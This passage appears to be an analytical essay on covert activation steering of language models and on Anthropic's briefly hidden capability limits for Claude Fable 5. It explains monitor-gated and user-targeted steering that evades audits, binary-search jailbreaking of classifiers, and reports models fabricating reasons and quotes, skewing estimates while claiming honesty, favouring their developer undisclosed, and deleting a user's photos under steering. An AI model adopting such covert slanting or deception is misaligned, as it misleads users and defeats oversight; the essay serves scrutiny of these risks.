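Suppression and unlearning restrict what a model shows about a subject. Steering could also change how a model analyses the questions it does answer. Suppose a city council asks a model to research and write a report on whether to build a tram line. Someone with write access could try to change which questions the model investigates, such as whether similar lines went over budget, and how much effort it gives them. They could also try to change which hypotheses it considers, such as whether bus lanes would work as well, and what it concludes or stresses.

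Readers would more easily notice that a report recommends the tram against its own figures than that it never mentions buses, because a report that leaves out an option can still look complete.

An operator would steer what a model investigates and concludes with the same kinds of edit as for any other steering. They could affect which questions it pursues by changing a direction behind its choice to refuse a request or to search for something, and affect its effort by changing a direction related to confidence. They could affect its hypotheses by strengthening or weakening its habit of doubting, or a particular concept such as buses, and affect its conclusions by changing a direction for approval or for a political position.

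The operator can apply the edit all the time, or let a monitor switch it on for one subject:

x′ = x + gαv

This is ordinary steering with a switch, g, which is 1 when the monitor flags the subject and 0 otherwise. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (Adarsh, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 method of this kind by Lee and colleagues, which uses a second direction to select the prompts to steer.

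Ordinary tests would probably miss such an edit. If trams come up in one question in a thousand and steering lowers accuracy on those questions by 20 percentage points, average accuracy falls by only 0.02 points. But an auditor could reword the question many times and look for answers that differ, because the model would write an unsteered report whenever the monitor missed the subject.

### Which questions the model takes up

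Steering can make a model refuse a question. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, found a direction between compliance and refusal in each of eight small open models. They compared activations on prompts that a model refused with those on prompts that it answered, giving more weight to the clearer cases. They then steer the model by setting the activation's component along this direction to a chosen value, which is similar to clamping.

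In Gemma 7B, steering towards compliance cut the average probability of refusing a set of harmful requests from 94% to 2%. Steering towards refusal raised refusals of harmless instructions from 2% to 100% in the same model, but only from 1% to 47% in Llama 2 7B.

Users are less likely to notice that a model failed to look something up than that it refused a request. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, choose whether to call a tool, meaning an outside program such as a search service. Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, but a probe could predict the choice with high accuracy before the model had written any.

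The researchers built a steering vector from the activations at that early point and tried it on 100 examples for each model, test and steering direction. At the strongest setting, steering towards a tool call changed the choice in 21% to 79% of cases, and steering away from one changed it in 11% to 58%. A vector for an unrelated true-or-false judgement changed no choices, so the effect didn't come merely from disturbing the model.

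In one example, a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, and the model searched for one when it wasn't steered. When it was steered away from tool calls, it wrote that the search tool might need a state as well as a city, and asked the user for more details. The reply looks careful, and nothing in it indicates that the model was steered.

Steering a model toward calling a tool also often led it to invent reasons. Two language models compared steered answers with unsteered ones, and on one test they gave the same classification to 58 cases where steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of them, the steered model made up facts or user wishes to justify the call. In the other five, it noted an obstacle and dismissed it. Reading a model's reasoning is therefore a poor way to find out whether someone has steered it, at least in models of this size.

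What a model looks up can strongly affect the report it writes. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) describes how an early document that supports one side can lead a research agent to run similar searches, open more documents on that side, and stop before it finds any counterevidence. Each citation may still support its sentence. The study involved no steering, but it suggests that slightly steering the first few searches might affect the whole report.

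### How much effort it gives

Reasoning models often keep checking an answer long after reaching it. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) tested three open 32-billion-parameter models on questions in maths, science and general knowledge. About 87% of attempts contained only one distinct answer, but the models proposed an answer about eight times on average before stopping.

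To find a direction for confidence, the researchers paused at each proposed answer and added the start of a sentence rating the model's confidence from 0 to 9. They calculated the expected rating from the probabilities of the ten digits, so if the model gave 7 and 9 a 50% chance each, the expected rating would be 8. The direction is the average activation for 100 high-rated answers minus the average for 100 low-rated ones.

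Adding this direction after a proposed answer midway through the reasoning shortened the rest by 1,323 tokens on average, and subtracting it lengthened the rest by 2,511. Accuracy changed little. The researchers also steered gently from the beginning or from the 5,000th token onwards, since anyone using the method in practice wouldn't know in advance where the proposed answers will appear. The table gives the average changes, with accuracy in percentage points.

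| Model | Length, steered from the start | Accuracy | Length, steered after 5,000 tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | −15.2% | −2.3 | −7.1% | −0.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | −8.4% | −0.4 | −3.0% | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | −20.0% | −1.2 | −10.4% | −0.7 |

Steering seems to reduce accuracy more on hard problems, where rechecking is more useful. On a difficult maths competition, steering from the start lowered Olmo's accuracy from 80.8% to 75.8%, though the difference is only six answers out of 120 and could be chance. Cheng and colleagues suggest that too much confidence early on makes the model continue past steps where it should have backtracked.

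Researchers can check the answers to maths problems, but it would be harder to measure how much worse the tram report would be if the model accepted its first cost estimate. Steering towards confidence also tended to make the wording of the proposed answers more confident, so the council would get a report that had been checked less but sounded more certain.

An operator might not need to steer a model throughout its reasoning. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that after reasoning models process a question, but before they begin to answer, they represent how long they will reason.

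Some models skip their reasoning on particular subjects without any steering, presumably because of their training. Cyberey and Evans tested three Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. The models skipped their reasoning on 60% to 75% of 1,455 prompts likely to offend the Chinese Communist Party, but on at most 5% of harmful prompts and 3% of harmless ones. In a third or more of the sensitive cases, the models skipped their reasoning but still answered, often following the Chinese government's position.

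(These rates may be higher than for political questions in general. The researchers drew some of the prompts from a collection of questions that an earlier Qwen model had refused.)

The researchers then found a direction in the model's activations for skipping its reasoning. Right after the marker that opens the reasoning, one token leads the model to close it at once and another leads it to continue. They scored each prompt by the difference between the two tokens' probabilities and built the direction from activations weighted by that score. Steering along this direction could make the 7-billion-parameter model skip its reasoning either more often or less often.

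Steering could also change what the model concluded. Without steering, the model skipped its reasoning when asked about Taiwan's independence and upheld the One-China principle. With moderate steering it reasoned and described the question as complex, and with strong steering it called Taiwan an independent nation. The researchers derived the steering direction only from whether the model reasoned, yet steering along it also changed the model's position. This is a single example, and the strongest setting was outside the range the researchers had designed their scale for, so it doesn't show how often changing a model's reasoning effort also changes its conclusions.

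### Which hypotheses it considers

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, looked for activation directions behind four reasoning habits: turning back to try another approach, expressing doubt, testing an idea on examples, and bringing in outside knowledge. They ran three reasoning models on 500 tasks and used another model to label the sentences that showed each habit. The direction for a habit is the average activation around those sentences minus the overall average.

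On 50 new tasks, adding the vector for backtracking, doubt or testing examples made that habit more common, and subtracting the vector made it less common. The researchers measured how much of the text showed each habit, so the results don't show whether the answers improved.

The vector that makes a model backtrack probably does more than promote words such as "wait". *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) derived such a vector from a base model that had not yet been trained to reason at length. The vector didn't promote such words in the base model, but it still made the reasoning model later trained from it backtrack more often.

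These vectors affect how readily a model looks for alternatives, not which alternatives it finds. With less doubt, the model writing the tram report might never consider buses, but it might also miss a mistake in the passenger forecast. The vectors in *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) are a little more selective. They steer a model towards lines of reasoning that make progress on a problem, but not towards a hypothesis that the operator picked.

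To control a particular hypothesis, an operator would need to change something the model reasons from. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested this in a simple setting. Models with 7 billion parameters learned to apply known rules to a system and write down its state after each step. When the researchers changed the internal representation of one written state without changing the text, the model applied the next step to the changed value. For example, if the written state is 5 and the next step is to add 3, a model whose internal value has been changed to 7 will write 10.

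Readers can catch that mistake because they know the rule. If someone changed a model's internal estimate of tram passengers in the same way, the report might not contain such an obvious contradiction. But the experiment used models trained for the task, and according to the paper, not every edit that changes a model's behaviour works this way.

### Steering by editing an explanation

Natural language autoencoders offer a way to write such a change in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the description of an activation, edit it, and have the reconstructor turn both versions back into activations. The difference gives the steering vector:

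Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

x′ = x + α‖x‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

R is the reconstructor. The second line scales the difference to a fraction α of the activation's length. Suppose the original description gives (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the edited one gives (0, 0.8, 0.6). The difference is (−0.6, 0, 0.6). With α = 0.5, the activation (2, 1, 0) becomes about (1.2, 1, 0.8).

In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, and the model normally finished the couplet with "starving rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, and steered the model at that one token. The model then wrote endings such as "ferocious mouse".

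The edit worked only about half the time. Some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", so the edit had not given the model a coherent new plan. The edited description also contained the word "mouse", so steering might simply have made that word more likely.

A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the descriptions at the end of the formula, replacing mentions of a reward with mentions of a penalty. After this change, the model gave odd numbers more often than after steering with a random vector, and it always answered with a number.

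The edit changed the model's representation of which answers would earn a reward, and the model chose its number accordingly, even though the edit didn't specify which number to write. This is closer to changing a premise than to making a particular word more likely, although the task had only two kinds of answer and the model's behaviour on this prompt was brittle.

The method needs no sets of contrasting examples, so once an operator has an autoencoder trained for the model, they could try a new edit as quickly as they can type it. *VERS* (2026) extends edited explanations to reasoning models and examines whether a steering vector from one model can be used in another.

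### What it concludes or stresses

The most direct evidence on steering conclusions comes from a study of political perspective. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) prompted three models with about 7 billion parameters each to write statements as each of 552 American lawmakers. They recorded the outputs of the attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention step, and trained a probe on each head to predict the lawmaker's score on a standard scale based on voting records, from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

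The best probes ranked unseen lawmakers well, with correlations of about 0.85. The models might have memorized the scores, so the researchers tried the same probes on text in the style of 400 news outlets. The probes' outputs still correlated with independent ratings of the outlets' slant, at 0.72 to 0.80.

The researchers then steered the models by pushing the most predictive heads along the probes' directions, and collected 1,134 statements on nine issues, including immigration, abortion and gun control. GPT-4o rated each statement's slant from 1 to 7. Its ratings of a sample had closely matched those of ten politically mixed human raters. When the researchers steered at least 64 heads at once, the correlation between the strength of steering and the slant was 0.61 for Llama 2, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna.

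A correlation of 0.61 means the steering accounts for roughly 37% of the variation in slant, and one of 0.38 for about 15%. Steering therefore shifted the average slant but did not determine the slant of any one statement. Its effects were weaker on free speech and trust in science. Stronger steering than the researchers used made the text incoherent. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) also reports steering political leaning through attention heads, in several languages.

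In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) trained a probe on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and used its direction to steer Llama 3.1 8B on 150 unfinished sentences about policy. The model completed "Medicare for All would" with a promise of fairer insurance for every American when steered left, and with a description of the policy as "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right.

Other completions were less predictable. Steering in either direction produced arguments against repealing Obamacare. On adding justices to the Supreme Court, an idea mostly associated with Democrats, steering left produced text opposing it, while steering right produced text saying it would be constitutional. Good probes often make poor steering directions, and this one seems to have affected the text's sources and tone as much as its position.

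The steered model also invented quotations. At the weakest setting, it attributed a prediction of a 20–30% tax increase to a real Republican congressman, and Tam could find no source for it. A fact-checker could catch such a quotation, which makes this kind of steering easier to expose. Steering may not be the only cause of the fabrications, because the model also made up a newspaper byline when Tam removed the partisan direction. Removing it didn't make the answers neutral either, as the model then called Medicare for All a step back for patient care.

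### Whether a long analysis could change unnoticed

No published study appears to show researchers steering a long analysis to a conclusion chosen in advance without a visible loss of quality. The political experiments come closest to steering conclusions, but Kim and colleagues asked for statements that began "I believe that", and Tam had the model finish sentences, so neither steered a long analysis. Cheng and colleagues steered reasoning thousands of tokens long, but they changed its length, not the answer it reached.

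Long texts may be harder to steer. Cheng and colleagues used a strength of 0.5 to rewrite a single proposed answer, but only 0.1 when steering from the beginning, to avoid incoherent text. Weak steering may not overturn a conclusion that the evidence in a report clearly supports.

Steering can also affect the quality of a model's writing. Adarsh and colleagues steered three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters on eleven behaviours, such as preferring an immediate reward to a larger later one. Another model scored the answers for 15 qualities. Each comparison covered one model and one behaviour. Steered answers were more ambiguous in 94% of comparisons and more contradictory in 91%. They supported their claims with evidence less well in 49% of comparisons and better in 33%.

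The researchers could repair some of this by adding a second vector for the affected quality. This restored the original level in 78% of the cases they tried, but in only 63% when the lost quality was depth of reasoning. The model usually kept the preference that the first vector had given it. Of the 484 successful repairs they read, only 74% were free of defects such as repetition, so fewer than three in five attempts both restored the quality and avoided such defects. They fixed one quality at a time and didn't try to remove the contradictions or the ambiguity, which were the most consistent signs of steering.

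This offers little comfort, because models can already slant an answer without being steered. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for their most accurate estimate of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt added that the user had a bet and would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause if it fell on the other.

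In one run, an estimate below 40 million would benefit a good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million spots, then repeatedly revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million. The summary of its reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as honest. A user who saw only this answer would find both the number and the steps behind it plausible.

The researchers found the bias by reversing the condition and comparing many answers to the two versions. The biases were often small, and nobody had chosen them. Still, the results show that a model can produce a slanted estimate that reads like a careful one. The lack of a successful steering experiment is therefore weak evidence that steering couldn't produce such estimates.

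### Who chose the change, and who can contest it

The same edit can be acceptable in one setting and unacceptable in another. The limits Anthropic announced for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 made this a practical question. The four cases below are hypothetical because that makes it easier to vary one condition at a time.

| Hypothetical case | Who chose the change | Who knows of it | Whom it serves | Who can contest it |
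|---|---|---|---|---|
| A medical model steered to check drug interactions | The hospital's medicines committee | The doctors who use it | Patients | The doctors, through the committee |
| A policy model steered away from maintenance costs | An official who wants a project approved | The official and the supplier | Supporters of the project | Nobody outside the office |
| A research assistant steered away from faults in its developer's products | The developer | The developer | The developer | Nobody outside the company |
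| A person who steers a model on their own computer | The user | The user | The user | The user, who can switch it off |

The medical case looks best, but well-intended steering can still fail. A model steered strongly towards drug interactions might give less attention to a wrong dose, or warn so often that doctors stop reading the warnings. Because the doctors know about the change, they can connect such failures to it and ask the committee to weaken the steering. If the supplier had made the same change without telling anyone, patients might benefit just as much at first, but a doctor who noticed that the model was missing dosing errors would have no reason to suspect steering.

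In the policy case, leaving out a cost isn't wrong in itself, and analysts often do it and say so. Suppose the tram would bring benefits worth 120 million, cost 90 million to build and need 50 million in maintenance. The city would lose 20 million, but a report that left out maintenance would show a gain of 30 million. Readers who know about the omission can subtract the 50 million, while those who don't will find no false statement in the report to alert them.

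Telling the official's colleagues would not be enough either, because the taxpayers who will have to pay for the maintenance never use the model. The disclosure has to be in the report itself, where the people who rely on it can see it. Even then, the report could omit more than it discloses, since a direction for maintenance may overlap with one for safety inspections.

The research assistant is the clearest case of misuse, because the people who rely on it would object if they knew about the steering. If the developer is concerned that the model makes unfair or legally risky claims about the company, it could address this openly by having the model decline to assess the company's products and suggest another source.

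A user could look for this kind of steering by asking the same question about a rival's product. In a similar test, Betley and colleagues told models that a user was thinking of investing in an AI company and asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI, and mostly didn't disclose that the company had influenced its answer. That experiment involved no steering, so a user who finds such a difference can't tell whether steering caused it. The test would also miss an edit that a monitor switched on for both products.

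Kim and colleagues warn that providers could use methods like theirs to deliver deliberately biased answers without public discussion. Cyberey and Evans imagine a vendor that steers its model towards refusal for children and towards compliance for businesses under contract. A parent might welcome the setting for children, but a child and a business customer would then get different answers to the same question, and neither would know why unless the vendor told them.

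People who run an open model on their own computer can decide for themselves how to steer it. A novelist might steer a model towards one political voice, or a researcher towards more doubt. Cyberey and Evans point out that a dissident could use their method to read about censored events, and a criminal could use it to remove a model's safeguards. The user's consent is enough only when the steering affects no one else. If the novelist published a steered essay as an impartial analysis, its readers would not know that the model had been steered.

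## The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted partners and Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights but stricter safeguards, to the general public. When a classifier flagged a request to Fable as concerning cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs), the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice about the switch.

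Anthropic chose to treat requests for help with building frontier language models differently. Fable would answer them itself, but less effectively, without users knowing. The policy appeared in Section 1.5 of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a 319-page document on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic replaced the passage two days later, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay from 10 June, reprints it in full. The original passage gives three examples of such work: building pretraining pipelines, building infrastructure to spread training over many machines, and designing chips for machine learning. Anthropic would limit Fable's effectiveness "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning".

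A modified prompt might contain an instruction that the user never sees. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods such as LoRA train extra weights, which an operator can load for only some requests.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The limits could have affected a large share of those organisations' requests. If they sent 0.1% of all traffic, and every affected request came from them, the limits would have applied to 30% of their requests. If they were big customers that sent 1% of all traffic, the share would have been 3%.

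Anthropic published the policy, but each use of it was a covert intervention, meaning a change to how a model processes a request, made without telling the user at the time. A customer who had read the system card knew that Fable might hold back on some requests, but could not find out which. Many customers probably didn't know even that, because Anthropic's launch announcement left the policy out. Its list of the areas that Fable's classifiers covered named only the three with a visible fallback, and it promised to inform users whenever a fallback occurred.

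### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic worried that Fable would speed up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but such terms do little to stop the people most willing to break them. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic later named foreign adversaries as the main target, against whom account bans are almost useless.

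Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing the company's researchers and had not doubled the pace of its AI progress. Mowshowitz sees some tension between that conclusion and a limit meant to stop the same model from helping competitors. The two are compatible if a speedup of less than double still matters. Anthropic found that AI substantially sped up well-defined engineering tasks, and building a training pipeline involves many such tasks.

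Neither the risk nor the terms of service explains why Anthropic hid the limits. A visible block also works on customers who ignore the terms, as long as they can't get around it, and Anthropic repeats both reasons in the revised card, which describes a visible block. Anthropic did not explain why it had hidden the limits until it withdrew them.

### Protest and reversal

Criticism began within hours of the release. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, calling the hidden loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model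 for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison wrote that he believed Anthropic had never announced silent interventions of this kind before.

Anthropic backed down late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the release, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. In a statement to *Wired*, the company promised to make the limits visible, admitted that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Willison (2026) quotes the statement in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*.

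(Some accounts get the original policy wrong. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* both describe it as quietly sending requests to a weaker model. In fact, Section 1.5 had stated that Fable would not fall back to a different model.)

In a longer statement, Anthropic's developer account explained why the limits were hidden. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could aim an invisible safeguard at a narrower set of requests, which let it release Fable quickly with very few false positives. Making the limits visible would mean more false positives until Anthropic had improved the classifiers.

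Under the new policy, Claude's apps visibly send flagged requests to an Opus model. Developers whose programs send requests to Claude get a refusal with a reason, and can choose to have Opus answer instead. Users can report mistakes through feedback buttons or an appeal form. In an update to *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert credited Anthropic for the quick change but wrote that it did not fully restore trust.

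On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The hidden limits were therefore in use for a few days at most. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 in late June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

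### Which method Anthropic used

The public doesn't know which of the listed methods Anthropic applied to any request, or whether it used steering vectors at all. The words "such as" mean the list may be incomplete. In the revised card, Anthropic describes the initial version only as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", which could mean a changed prompt, changed activations or extra weights loaded for certain requests. The case shows that a leading developer considered steering a practical way to weaken a commercial model's answers, but it doesn't show that steering worked.

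According to the card, early prototypes made Mythos 5's reasoning fail repeatedly, and the model showed signs of distress. Anthropic tracked these signs in the model's behaviour and with probes on its activations, and found no increase with the version it launched. Strong steering can cause reasoning failures, as O'Brien and colleagues found when they amplified a refusal feature, but a confusing hidden instruction or badly trained extra weights could also cause them.

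The stated aim was to make Fable less useful for one kind of work, not to lead anyone to a conclusion that Anthropic had chosen. Some critics worried about deliberately planted bugs, but the published policy doesn't mention any. Weaker help can still mislead people, though. If a research team asks Fable to implement a new training method and Fable does it poorly, the method may seem to bring no improvement. The team may then decide that the idea is bad and drop it, because they couldn't see that Fable's help had been weakened.

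### Why a hidden limit is harder to get around

A visible block gives an attacker feedback. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* cites boundary-point jailbreaking, a method from the UK AI Security Institute that repeatedly changes a prompt based on whether a classifier flags it. The method had found universal jailbreaks, prompts that work for a wide range of forbidden requests, against Anthropic's classifiers.

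Suppose a request contains 16 phrases, and one of them triggers the limit. If the limit visibly blocks the request, an attacker can submit half of the phrases, see whether they are blocked, and continue with whichever half contains the trigger. This finds the trigger in four attempts. If the limit is hidden, the attacker has to judge whether the answers have become worse. If it lowers the success rate on a coding task from 60% to 40%, telling those rates apart with reasonable confidence takes about 100 attempts for each version of the prompt, so the whole search would take several hundred.

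That would stop a casual user, but a rival company or government could afford it. Commenters on the essay disagreed about how well secrecy would work against such opponents. One expected Chinese developers to recognise the pattern within hours. Another doubted this, because the developers would never have seen the unrestricted model's work on such tasks.

A hidden limit can also be narrower than a visible one. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic explains that its visible classifiers block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past a classifier reaches only those requests. A wider margin gives more protection but blocks more innocent users. Attackers learn less from each attempt against a hidden limit, so its margin can be smaller. Mowshowitz, who strongly opposed the secrecy, concedes that if only the model's outputs counted, the hidden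 limit was the most user-friendly option that met Anthropic's requirements.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* objects that if secrecy works so well, Anthropic had even more reason to use it against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Anthropic's explanation only partly addresses this. The company had doubled the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards in the month before the launch, and it accepted many false positives in that area. For frontier development, secrecy seems to have been partly a substitute for a robust classifier that the company had not had time to build.

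### What secrecy costs users

People who see a block can report it if it is a mistake. According to the essay, such complaints made Anthropic's earlier classifiers more accurate. When a limit is hidden, users don't know there is a mistake to report. A company could also gradually extend the limit to more subjects, and outsiders would notice at most a general decline in quality. Anthropic's claim of very few false positives may have been correct, but its customers had no way to check it.

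After the reversal, one commenter said they were switched to Opus 4.8, with a notice, while asking Fable to find and fix possible errors in the mathematics of a published machine-learning paper. The answers were good enough that the commenter would not have detected the switch without the notice. A hidden limit would presumably have been just as hard to detect.

Secrecy also gives users reason to doubt answers that were not limited. Suppose 10% of Fable's ordinary answers are poor, and 80% of its limited ones. For an average user, with 0.03% of requests limited, about one in 400 poor answers would come from a limited request. At an organisation where 30% of requests were limited, about three in four would. A machine-learning researcher who got a poor answer would not know which case was closer to their own.

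Mowshowitz argues that the suspicion of hidden limits does more damage than the limits themselves. In his view, visibly moving 0.3% of requests to a weaker model would be much better than secretly limiting 0.03% and leaving people worried about 3%. The percentages are illustrative, but the argument is sound, because a person who suspects a hidden limit may recheck the work or switch to another model even if no limit applied.

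Safety researchers had particular reason to worry, because much of their work involves training models or studying how training changes them. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes many conversations with such researchers in the day after the release. Almost none could tell whether their work would trigger the limits, so they were very hesitant to use Fable. If Fable can speed up research, the policy could have slowed even the safety work that the limits didn't apply to.

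The policy also conflicted with one of the card's own safety arguments, because the hidden limits were designed so that developers would not notice them. Anthropic considers the risk that Claude might undermine research at other AI developers of its own accord. One weak safeguard it cites is that these developers would probably notice steps towards serious harm, either in the model's written reasoning or because its actions were clumsy.

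Critics also suspected a commercial motive, since the limits would hold back Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic calls the limits "competitive use safeguards" in one heading of the revised card. Mowshowitz thinks a company can legitimately stop rivals from using its product to build competing ones. A commercial motive doesn't rule out a sincere concern about safety, but it gives outsiders more reason to check whose requests a company limits, which they can't do if the limits are hidden.

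Mowshowitz also thought some of the outrage was excessive, because every AI company restrains its models in ways users can't see, for example to keep them from writing sexual or violent text. Such hidden restraints are common, but the Fable policy would have gone further by giving paying customers deliberately weaker work on the tasks they requested, while the model appeared to be doing its best.

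### How the visible biology block changed

If complaints help correct visible limits, Fable's biology block should have improved. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing this would produce many false positives. On 10 June, a writer for Understanding AI asked Fable "What is protein?" and was moved to a weaker model, though the same question soon got a normal answer. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the excessive blocking became a running joke and that harmless requests sometimes stopped a session mid-task.

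Anthropic announced a narrower block on 7 August in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Over several weeks, it had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, the new classifier sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Questions about symptoms, lab results and basic biology got through far more often. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

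That is a large correction in two months, and the model was unavailable for nearly three weeks of that time. It is weaker evidence that visibility caused the correction. Anthropic had deliberately made the block too broad and planned to refine it before users complained. It can also count how often a classifier triggers whether or not users see the result, so it could have refined a hidden limit too. The 85% figure measures only fallbacks, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining blocks are unjustified or whether dangerous requests now get through more often.

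Because the interventions were visible, anyone could check the change by asking Fable a biology question that it had previously blocked and seeing which model answered. If Anthropic had announced an 85% cut in hidden interventions, its customers could not have checked the claim.

Visible limits can also become stricter. Before Fable returned in July, Anthropic trained a new cybersecurity classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic adjusted its safeguards again when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to Axios's *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The 85% figure covers only biology, so it does not show whether the limit on frontier development has become more accurate since Anthropic made it visible.

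## Does access to features create a new danger of misuse?

Anthropic hid each use of its limits on Fable 5, but it did publish the policy. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, an essay about the episode, warns that a company could make such changes without disclosing anything. For example, a model trained to be impartial could start to favour one company or government whenever a classifier flagged a sensitive subject. The case for treating access to features as a new danger of this kind rests on five claims:

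1. People can find features that control how a model analyses a question.
2. They can limit a change to chosen subjects or users.
3. Users, testers and the model itself will often fail to notice the change.
4. Access to features adds something to what hidden prompts, fine-tuning and filters already allow.
5. Some of the people with this access will have a reason to abuse it.

If the fourth claim is false, the danger could still be serious, but it wouldn't be new.

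### Finding a feature that controls the analysis

The experiments on tool use, confidence and political slant found directions that change parts of an analysis, at least in small open models. A direction can also change what a model chooses to do. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) steered Qwen2.5-32B with a direction that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of similar states, and had the model choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp. It deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials, compared with 16% to 29% when Ferrara used a direction for sadness.

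One objection is that operators can't reliably find a useful direction. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes a classifier trained on 1.4 million steered answers, covering 150 concepts, to predict from the first few steps of an answer whether steering would work. Its macro-F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was only about 0.7 on new concepts. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reports that success also depends heavily on which activations are used to make the vector. The best activations came from moments when the model was about to produce the behaviour, rather than from any text that contained it. An operator who averaged activations over texts about buses might therefore get a direction that detects buses well but has no effect on whether the model considers them.

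However, the operator needs only one direction that works, and can discard the failures in private. If each candidate had a 5% chance of working, 60 candidates would give a 95% chance of at least one success. The operator must also be able to recognise a success, which is easy for a choice between two buttons but takes a lot of work for a long report. The claim that access to features creates a new danger is well supported for simple choices and habits of reasoning, but unproven for steering a long analysis to a particular conclusion.

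### Limiting the change to chosen subjects or users

An operator who wants to steer answers on one subject needs a monitor to detect that subject, and monitors make mistakes, as Fable's biology block did. If a monitor for transport policy wrongly flagged 0.1% of requests on other subjects, a service with a million requests a day would steer about 1,000 unrelated answers, and someone could notice the steering in any of them.

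Choosing by user avoids this problem, because the operator already knows which account sent each request. Forethought warns that a company could target a demographic group, a political party or one person. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, describes a design in which the strength of the intervention depends on a profile of the user. Applied to a steering vector, it would be

x′ = x + α(u)v

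where α(u) is high for users whose profile suggests that they are receptive to a message, and low for those likely to resist it. Camargo presents this as technically feasible and not as something any company is known to do.

An edit limited to the city council's accounts would not change other customers' answers, so an auditor with an ordinary account could ask about trams a thousand times and never get a steered answer. A company could very likely do this, because limiting an edit to certain users requires no advance in interpretability.

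### Whether the model notices

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Claude models can detect a concept placed in their activations. To make a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations on a prompt to talk about bread and subtracted the average activations for other words. In the test prompt, Lindsey explained that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether the model detected one. The model succeeded only if it reported an injection before writing the word and named the concept correctly.

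At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. In one failed trial with the vector for "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then wrote that the ocean remained calm.

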